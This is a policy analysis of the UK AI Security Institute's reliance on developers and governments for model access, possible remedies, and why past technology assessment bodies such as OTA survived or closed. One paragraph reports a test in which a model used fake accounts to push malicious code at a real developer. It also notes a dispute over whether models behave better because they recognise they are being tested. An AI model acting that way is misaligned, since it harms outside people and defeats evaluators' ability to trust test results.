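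The government has published its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI as well, but it does not say how far developers cooperate in practice. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Westminster Brief. In 2024, Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the House of Commons science committee had found that AISI could not get access to some developers' models. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models, according to a statement carried by WiredGov.

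#### Money and public contracts

The British government also buys from, or works with, the companies that AISI tests. Google DeepMind plans to explore a version of its Gemini models for government departments. Anthropic is developing an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, and OpenAI is working with the Ministry of Justice, according to a ministerial answer on Westminster Brief. A minister who had given millions of citizens an assistant would not welcome a report that they were relying on it too much.

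Developers also help pay for some of AISI's research program. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) lists a Google DeepMind scientist on the project's advisory board. This is a smaller problem than relying on developers for model access, because the project's grants go to outside researchers, so AISI could lose OpenAI's money without losing any of its testers.

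### The interruption of September and October 2026

On September 9, 2026, news outlets reported that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced models in future. Anthropic said that only a set of American organizations had access to the model, and that the company was working with the US government to offer it to more partners, including some abroad.

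On September 22, the day President Trump met Prime Minister Burnham at the United Nations, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly wrote that AISI would reportedly not get to test these models either.

Politico explained two days later that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report the next day.

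The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. The reason for the change is unclear because neither the administration nor the two companies immediately commented (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). By then the British government was preparing to push for tougher AI security measures and international regulation (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026).

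Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counting from the news about Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least 32 days and affected at least four models. AISI could presumably test a publicly available model after its release and lose only its head start. The interruption mattered more for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organizations.

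### Dependence on companies and on governments

In early September, Anthropic seemed to have decided on its own to bypass AISI. By the end of the month, the decision looked much more like American policy. Who made the decision matters for publication because a company and a government have different reasons to withhold access.

A developer that dislikes a finding has a motive to punish the institute that published it. The White House's stated reasons, however, had nothing to do with AISI's findings. If those were its real reasons, gentler reports might have pleased developers, but they would not have protected AISI's access from a foreign government. An institute may still be tempted to soften its findings, since goodwill from companies can seem more valuable when access is already insecure.

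An institute also depends on its own government, which might object to bad news about jobs more strongly than any developer would. ABC News reports that critics of the US center already fear its informal reporting line to the White House could mute its findings.

Parliament can help by questioning the institute directly, but this has not always been easy. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director on September 7 to press for a meeting it had first requested in July. AISI had not confirmed the request until that week. The delay may only mean that AISI was busy, but if such delays became normal, members of Parliament would struggle to find out whether anyone had asked AISI to change a report.

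### What AISI's record shows

AISI has published findings that embarrassed developers. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI reported in October 2026 that the model had engaged in serious misconduct during a test. The article also says AISI publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized they were being tested.

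The timing is encouraging, because AISI had regained access to American models that same month and might have preferred to avoid a quarrel. But the model had targeted a real software developer outside the test, so AISI would have found it hard to say nothing. Anthropic also investigated the incident and agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested.

Findings about a model's weaknesses are often useful to its developer, which can fix them and share credit with the AI Security Institute (AISI) for a safer product. The government says that AISI's results lead to "tangible changes" in models before release, according to Westminster Brief. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their own accounts of this work, which AISI promoted in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

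A finding about society may offer the company nothing comparable. Suppose an institute found that people who talked to an AI companion every day for six months saw their friends less. The developer could make the companion less engaging, but users pay for it because it is engaging. If the companion had 10 million subscribers paying £10 a month and one in ten left because of the report, the company would lose £120 million a year in revenue. If the institute found instead that companies hired fewer junior staff after buying an AI agent, the problem would be even harder for the developer to fix, because the agent would be doing what the developer advertised.

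Social findings are also easier to dispute than security flaws. A company can usually check a reported security flaw by repeating the attack, but it has no such direct test of whether its product made people lonely or attracted people who already were. The company could reasonably ask for more analysis, and the institute might be unable to tell an honest objection from an attempt to stall.

A regular indicator would give a developer more leverage than a single test does. Once AISI has tested a model, the developer cannot take back the result. But if an indicator relies on the developer's records, the developer can stop supplying them after a bad year, which would end the series just as it began to show something important.

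AISI's existing research on society is some evidence that it would publish unwelcome findings. Its persuasion study in *Science* reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o became less accurate when told to argue from facts. However, the researchers recruited participants and collected the data themselves, so OpenAI had no user records to withhold. AISI has not yet shown that it would publish an equally unwelcome result from data that a developer supplied and could stop supplying.

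The public record is also biased, since it doesn't include findings that an institute softened or dropped. It shows only that AISI is sometimes frank. The US center had published model reports before, so Congress could ask why it had stopped. If an institute had no regular publishing schedule, outsiders might not notice that a result was missing.

### Possible remedies

There are at least four ways to reduce the conflict. They protect against different kinds of pressure:

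| Remedy | If a developer objects | If a foreign government intervenes | If the institute's own ministers object | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right to data | Strong for products sold in the country | Weak | None | Less willing cooperation |
| Publication rights in agreements | Protects findings from data already supplied | None | Some, if the terms are public | Developers may share less |
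| Data from other sources | Strong | Strong | None | Money, and little detail on private use |
| Separate reporting body | Fairly strong | Some | Strong if the law protects its independence | A second organization, with less technical knowledge |

#### A legal right to data

In October 2026, shortly after AISI's access returned, the British government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. A power to test platforms might not let the government demand records of how people use them.

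The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could probably enforce a right to usage data more easily than a right to unreleased models. A company with millions of British customers would have a reason to comply with a demand for usage data, because it would want to keep those customers. But a company could avoid handing over an unreleased model by deciding not to sell it in Britain. If the US government prohibited the transfer of a model that the British government demanded, the company would have to disobey one of them.

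Defenders of the voluntary system reply that it has produced more than compulsion might have. By October 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models through voluntary cooperation, according to Westminster Brief. A minister told Parliament that AISI has early access because developers respect it, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief. A company forced to cooperate might send only what the law required, through its lawyers, and stop lending its researchers. AISI's partnership with Google DeepMind includes an exchange of ideas, which no law could compel.

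This reply is convincing for model testing, because evaluators often need a developer's help to understand a new system. It is weaker for monitoring society, because a monitor mainly needs the same figures every quarter, such as how many people use a chatbot for emotional support, and even a reluctant company can supply those. Economists already get useful employment figures from the wage records that American employers must file.

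Nobody knows how much developers would hold back if the law required them to cooperate, because Britain has not tried it. Voluntary cooperation has failed at least twice, in the refusals that members of Parliament reported in 2024 and in the interruption in 2026. In a 2026 letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Ministers could keep the voluntary agreements and use legal powers only when a developer refused.

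#### Publication rights in agreements

The government could also negotiate terms that let AISI publish its findings without the developer's approval. For example, a developer might have 30 days to point out factual errors and trade secrets in a draft. AISI would then decide which changes to make, attach any objections the developer still had, and publish on a date fixed in advance.

This remedy would be easy to adopt, and the government could propose it before the Google DeepMind memorandum expires in 2028. The main drawback is that developers might withhold sensitive data if they knew they could not stop a report. The clause would protect findings already made, but a developer could still withdraw after publication and stop supplying data.

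Publishing the terms would help outsiders spot a breach. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives transparency as one reason for releasing AISI's test evidence. Officials could apply the same principle to draft reviews and to the names of developers that refuse to take part. Naming companies might damage relationships, which is probably one reason ministers have avoided it.

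#### Data from other sources

A monitor would have less to fear from developers if it relied on them for less of its data. It could survey the public, ask employers, or pay volunteers to share their chat histories. The government could also collect data through its own purchases of AI. For example, a ministry buying a system that recommends decisions on welfare claims could require the supplier to record each recommendation separately from the official's final decision. The ministry would own those records, so the supplier could not withdraw them after an unwelcome report.

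These sources are expensive or incomplete. Public contracts would show how officials use AI but not how teenagers use it at home. Volunteers who share their chat histories may differ from people who refuse. Researchers can also still depend on a company in smaller ways, because they need accounts to test its products. Mozilla found that developers can suspend or close researchers' accounts for breaking the terms of service, even when the researchers are looking for safety problems.

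#### Separating access from reporting

The government could also have one body work with developers and another publish findings about society. For example, AISI could test how strongly new chatbots encourage emotional attachment, while the Office for National Statistics surveys the public about their reliance on chatbots. A developer hurt by the survey results could not punish the statisticians by withholding unreleased models, because the survey would not need them. The developer might still retaliate against AISI, though AISI would not have written the report.

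As with any division of the work, the statistical office would know less about the products, and two bodies would take longer to agree on definitions. But the statisticians would have less reason to worry about how developers would react, and Britain's separate statistics regulator could investigate if ministers interfered.

Making AISI more independent of ministers would not give it a source of data apart from developers. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, media reports had described an earlier plan for an AI bill that would make companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. That status would have given AISI some protection from ministers. The government has since moved it closer to them by placing it within the prime minister's office.

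For society-wide effects, having a separate body use data from other sources looks better than relying on AISI to publish findings that developers dislike. This would still leave gaps in what is known about private use. Parliament could fill some of them by requiring any company whose chatbot had more than, say, a million British users to send the statistical office a few totals each quarter, without names or conversations. AISI could help define those totals and check whether the companies had counted properly, without asking developers for permission to publish.

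## Whether a broad mandate makes such a body easier to abolish

Following AI's effects on society would take decades, so the organization doing it would have to survive several changes of government. Technology assessment bodies are public organizations that study the wider consequences of new technologies on behalf of a parliament or government. Several with very broad mandates still exist, but skeptics of a broad mandate can point to three others with such mandates that closed. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the most famous of these bodies, closed in 1995, and Denmark and the Flemish region of Belgium closed theirs in 2012.

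### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created OTA in 1972 because it had little technical advice of its own and no longer trusted what it heard from the White House. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the law required the office to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, including economic, social and political effects. Supporters of monitoring want an AI safety institute to do much the same for AI.

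Congress tried to keep party politics out of OTA. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board, and the chair alternated between the two houses. OTA could begin a study only if a committee chair or the board asked for one, or if the director had consulted the board. It could demand information from any federal department, but the law forbade it to run laboratories, so it could not test anything itself. Its annual budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. At its largest it had about 200 people, including contractors.

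A typical study took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a history of the office. Staff worked in small teams and consulted perhaps 2,000 outsiders a year, including companies and campaigners on opposite sides of an issue. Their reports set out several policy options without recommending one.

Some OTA reports had clear effects. After a committee asked about lie detectors in 1983, OTA reviewed the existing research and found no scientific basis for using them to screen staff. In 1988 Congress strictly limited employers' use of them. Most reports were less influential, and some were forgettable.

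#### The dispute over the agenda

OTA nearly failed in its first few years. Board members placed their own aides on its staff, and in 1977 a Republican quit the board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy ran it alone. Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor who became director soon afterwards, ended the patronage.

Peterson also wanted OTA to choose more of its own subjects. He listed long-term priorities, including food, water and population growth, with advice from more than 5,000 outsiders. Senator Orrin Hatch objected to the study of population, which would have covered contraception. According to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment*, the board also resented Peterson's attempt at autonomy. Peterson resigned in early 1979, after less than a year and a half. The next director, John Gibbons, went back to answering committees' requests, and OTA's reputation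 improved.

This is the best evidence in OTA's history that breadth caused trouble. But Peterson and Gibbons had the same legal mandate, and the office studied subjects as different as wheelchairs and nuclear weapons under Gibbons. The main difference was that under Gibbons, someone in Congress had usually asked for the study.

#### The missile-defense reports

The dispute that did OTA the most lasting harm began in April 1984, when the agency published a background paper on President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles. Ashton Carter, a physicist working under contract, wrote the paper and concluded that the chance of the shield working as promised was "so remote" that the country should not base its policy on it.

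OTA's usual panel of outside advisers had not reviewed the paper. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the project and said that Carter had disclosed sensitive information. Three experts whom Gibbons asked to review the paper advised him not to withdraw it, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defense. OTA published longer and more careful reports in 1985 and 1988, but neither offered much hope for the shield. In the 1988 report, OTA expected it to stop "a modest fraction" of Soviet missiles at best.

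OTA's most damaging quarrel was about a narrow technical question, whether a laser could destroy a missile in flight. This counts against the neutrality argument for confining AI safety institutes to testing, which assumes that such questions divide people less than social ones do. An institute that found a serious danger in a model the president had praised might be in much the same position as Carter.

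#### The votes of 1995

In November 1994 Republicans won control of both houses of Congress for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut spending. Their leaders wanted to cut $200 million from Congress's own $2.4 billion budget, according to the American Institute of Physics's *On the Edge* (1995). Senator Connie Mack, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for that budget, said he would end OTA's funding.

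In June, the House voted on a plan by Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, to give OTA $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service, which answers questions from members of Congress. The House rejected the plan 214 to 213. Democrats protested that Republican leaders had ignored two members who were trying to vote, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). The leaders agreed to set the result aside, and the House then approved the plan 220 to 204.

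In July the Senate voted 54 to 45 against a similar rescue, which AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) describes. Negotiators from the two houses agreed a week later to close OTA, and it shut on September 29. If five senators had changed sides, its work would probably have continued inside another agency. Explanations that treat the closure as inevitable are therefore hard to accept.

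### Why Congress closed OTA

Many Republicans long believed that OTA favored liberal policies. When Congress discussed a successor in 2019, Representative Bill Posey was still accusing OTA of having endangered national security with its work on missile defense, according to Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023). This resentment helps explain why some members wanted to close OTA, but it explains less about why they succeeded. Republicans controlled the Senate when the first two missile reports appeared, yet OTA kept its funding. Hatch, whose objections had helped drive out Peterson, was one of the sponsors of the Senate plan to save OTA's functions.

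Other critics said that OTA was too slow. Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee in 1995, complained that its reports often came after Congress had made its decisions. Julie Gorte, who had worked there, replied that OTA dealt with "termites in the basement", meaning slow-building problems, and left immediate threats to others. Her reply is fair, but legislators facing an immediate threat may not remember who warned them about the slow-building problems.

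Houghton's plan already cut OTA's budget by about a third. Rejecting it saved only another $15 million, less than 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself. The symbolism mattered more than the savings, because Republicans could say that they had eliminated an entire agency, which sounded better than trimming several.

The most convincing explanation is that OTA had too few defenders. It worked mainly for committee chairs, and the Democrats among them lost those positions in 1995. The many new members hardly knew the office existed. *Congressional Quarterly*, which AIP quoted that March, wrote that OTA had "no large, protective constituency, so it's an easy kill". Bruce Bimber, a political scientist who wrote a book on the office, linked this to its neutrality. *The Political Economy of Expertise* (Cato Unbound, 2019) summarizes his argument that avoiding firm positions left OTA with few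 enemies but no constituency to fight for it.

OTA's broad mandate played a smaller part in its abolition. Ron Packard, who managed the budget bill in the House, complained that OTA had extended its mission "beyond science". But he mostly argued that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, could do the same work. OTA's breadth probably made that claim easier to believe, since an office that studies both drug prices and Social Security's computers will seem to overlap with many others. Yet the Congressional Research Service covered at least as many subjects and survived. It had the advantage of answering requests from ordinary members as well as committee chairs.

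#### A successor inside GAO

Congress closed OTA by ending its funding, and the law that established the office remains on the books. The House rejected attempts to restore the funding by 252 to 115 in 2004, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004), and by 217 to 195 in 2018, according to Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018). The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left it out.

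Congress had more success with GAO. In 2002 it paid for a trial assessment there of the use of fingerprints and similar identifiers at the border, and GAO had produced 16 assessments by 2019. That year GAO created a science and technology team of 49 analysts, which grew to 150 full-time staff by 2023, roughly as many as OTA once had. The law that established OTA is still in force, although the office has no staff. The Congressional Research Service points out that GAO has no specific legal authority to do technology assessment.

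The move into GAO had a drawback. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, told Washington Monthly that the team did more auditing than long-range analysis and feared that GAO's culture was creeping into its assessments. In 2021, for example, the team warned that a planned system for detecting biological attacks might produce many false alarms, and the government withdrew it. This was useful, but the team was judging whether a device would work. If a monitor of AI's effects moved into an auditing or security body, it might also end up doing less long-range analysis.

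### Denmark and Flanders

The Danish parliament set up a temporary Board of Technology in 1986 and made it permanent by law in 1995. The board advised parliament and became known abroad for conferences at which ordinary citizens questioned experts. It left others to assess whether technologies worked, which makes it nearly the opposite of a body that tests models.

The Danish government planned in its 2012 budget to close the board. Directors of sister organizations in the European EPTA network protested in an open letter (EPTA 2011). The director of the Flemish institute signed it less than a month after his own parliament had decided to close that institute. Denmark repealed the law governing the board in 2012, and the organization continued as a private foundation funded by commissions, now called Democracy X.

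The Danish board attributed the change to "block politics" in its entry in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. As left and right grew further apart, members of parliament asked for fewer hearings and had less use for independent advice. *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies*, by Delvenne, Charlier and colleagues, cites the scholar Horst's explanation that Danes had come to take public debate about technology for granted and that many did not know the board existed, despite its fame abroad. Suspicion of left-wing bias is a poor explanation, because a center-left government was in office when the board's law was repealed.

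The Flemish Institute Society and Technology, founded by parliamentary decree in 2000, was much smaller than OTA, with four to six researchers. Members of parliament from various parties held half the seats on its 16-member board. Like OTA, it described legislators' options and left the choice to them.

In 2010 the Flemish parliament began reviewing its technology institute and two other institutes attached to it, a peace institute and a children's rights commissioner. According to EPTA, the parliament concluded that it should not pay for research that others could do better, and it closed the technology institute at the end of 2012. The Flemish government then moved the research and much of the budget to VITO, a public technology institute.

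Van Oudheusden (2013), in *The Politics of Independence and Neutrality*, examined why only the technology institute closed. It had repeatedly avoided taking positions to look independent, and the press paid much more attention to the other two bodies. It also had strong ties to left-wing parties despite its neutral image. The comparison is weak evidence that a broad mandate makes a body easier to abolish, since children's rights is a narrower subject than technology. But children's rights also has supporters who would notice if its commissioner were abolished.

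### Eight bodies compared

The Dutch, German and British parliamentary bodies have lasted longer. The Netherlands' Rathenau Institute dates from 1986 and is administratively part of the national academy of sciences. The German parliament has had an Office of Technology Assessment since 1990, run under contract by a research institute in Karlsruhe. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology began in 1989 with money from donors, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001.

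The UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had a narrower subject. The government created it in 2018 to advise on data and AI, and planned to establish it in law but never did. Its advisory board ended in 2023. By 2024 it was an ordinary part of the technology department, and that year the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

| Body | Breadth | Main client | Legal basis | Fate |
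|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment | All technology and its social effects | Committees of Congress | Own law | Lost its funding in 1995 |
| Danish Board of Technology | All technology, plus public debate | Parliament, government and public | Own law | Lost its law in 2012; now a private foundation |
| Flemish Institute Society and Technology | All technology, plus public debate | Flemish parliament | Own decree | Closed in 2012; research moved to VITO |
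| Rathenau Institute (Netherlands) | All science and technology, plus public debate | Parliament and public | Ministerial decree | Still operating |
| German parliamentary office | All technology and its social effects | Parliament | Parliament's rules and a contract | Still operating |
| UK parliamentary office | All science and technology | Both houses of Parliament | Decisions of Parliament | Still operating |
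| GAO technology team (US) | All technology, plus audits | Congress | None of its own | Still operating; has grown |
| UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Data and AI | Government | None | Lost its board and name |

The table does not support the claim that broad bodies are easier to abolish. Of the seven with broad mandates, four still operate and three closed. The only narrow one lost its separate identity within six years. But one narrow body is too few for a comparison, and technology assessment is broad almost by definition. A proper test would take every advisory body, broad or narrow, that several governments created in, say, the 1980s, and count how many of each kind were still working 20 years later. The table instead lists eight well-known bodies, and OTA is well known partly because it closed.

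Serving several political parties doesn't predict survival either. OTA and the Flemish institute both had members of rival parties on their boards, and both were abolished. They had also offered options without recommending one. The UK parliamentary office and the GAO team similarly avoid telling legislators what to do, but they have survived.

Most surprisingly, all three bodies with a law or decree of their own closed, while four of the five without one still operate. This could easily be chance, because four bodies picked at random from the eight would include all three with their own law or decree about one time in 14. Even if it isn't chance, the laws may not be the cause. Those three bodies also stood alone, while the survivors all sit inside a larger organization or depend on one to run them, and eight cases are too few to separate the effects of the two traits. Standing alone seems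 the more likely cause, because a legislature can end a separate agency with one line in a budget and take credit for it.

Placing a body inside a government department also carries risks, because a minister can rename or absorb it without a vote, as happened to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The safest hosts in the table are a parliament, an audit office and scientific institutions, because a minister cannot easily reorganize them.

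The three bodies that closed had lasted 21, 26 and 12 years, or about 20 on average. The oldest AI safety institutes are only three years old. Twenty years of comparable figures on how often officials overrule AI would be very valuable, even if the body that collected them then closed.

### What this means for AI safety institutes

Supporters of a narrow remit can argue that the 2025 renamings helped protect the institutes. The Trump administration could have closed the American institute, which the Biden administration had founded, but kept it with a security remit. The administration wanted misinformation and diversity removed from NIST's AI guidance, so an institute known for work on either would have been an obvious target. Britain's institute has kept its budget since its remit was narrowed, and has been promised more money.

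The US center's experience supports the opposite reading, because its narrow remit did not prevent disruption in 2026. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the center's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The White House also took closer control of the center's staff. Britain and the United States had both narrowed their institutes' remits in 2025, so a narrow remit cannot explain why the British institute grew and the American one struggled. Money and support from senior politicians are more likely explanations.

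Both readings are partly right. An institute probably does reduce its risk of closure by dropping subjects that its government dislikes. But it could drop them and still have a broad remit, for example by monitoring dependence on AI in hospitals, courts and power stations. An institute that worked only on security could still anger a president, as OTA did with a technical judgment about missiles. The strongest argument for a narrow remit is that it avoids work that others could do. Legislators made that complaint about OTA and the Flemish institute, and they could make it about an AI safety institute's surveys of office workers more easily than about its tests of unreleased models.

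An institute may also survive but lose part of its work. AISI is larger than it was in 2024, but its work on bias has ended. The Flemish institute closed, but much of its research continued at VITO. The Flemish outcome could be better for anyone who wants a long series of figures on human influence, provided the new host kept asking the same questions.

A law would protect an institute less than its supporters may expect. South Korea's institute has a legal basis in an article of the AI Basic Act, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would write the US center into law. Such laws restrain ministers, but they don't oblige a legislature to fund an institute. Congress stopped funding OTA without repealing the law that created it. The Korean institute's place inside a large research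 laboratory may protect it at least as well as the article does.

OTA's history suggests giving a monitor as many users as possible. A few committee chairs valued OTA highly, but most members of Congress lost nothing when it closed. If a British monitor published how often officials overrule AI in each parliamentary constituency, all 650 members of the House of Commons would have a reason to want the next year's figures. A survey with 5,200 answers could not produce such figures, because it would reach only about eight people in each constituency. They would have to come from records the government already holds from benefits offices, schools and hospitals.
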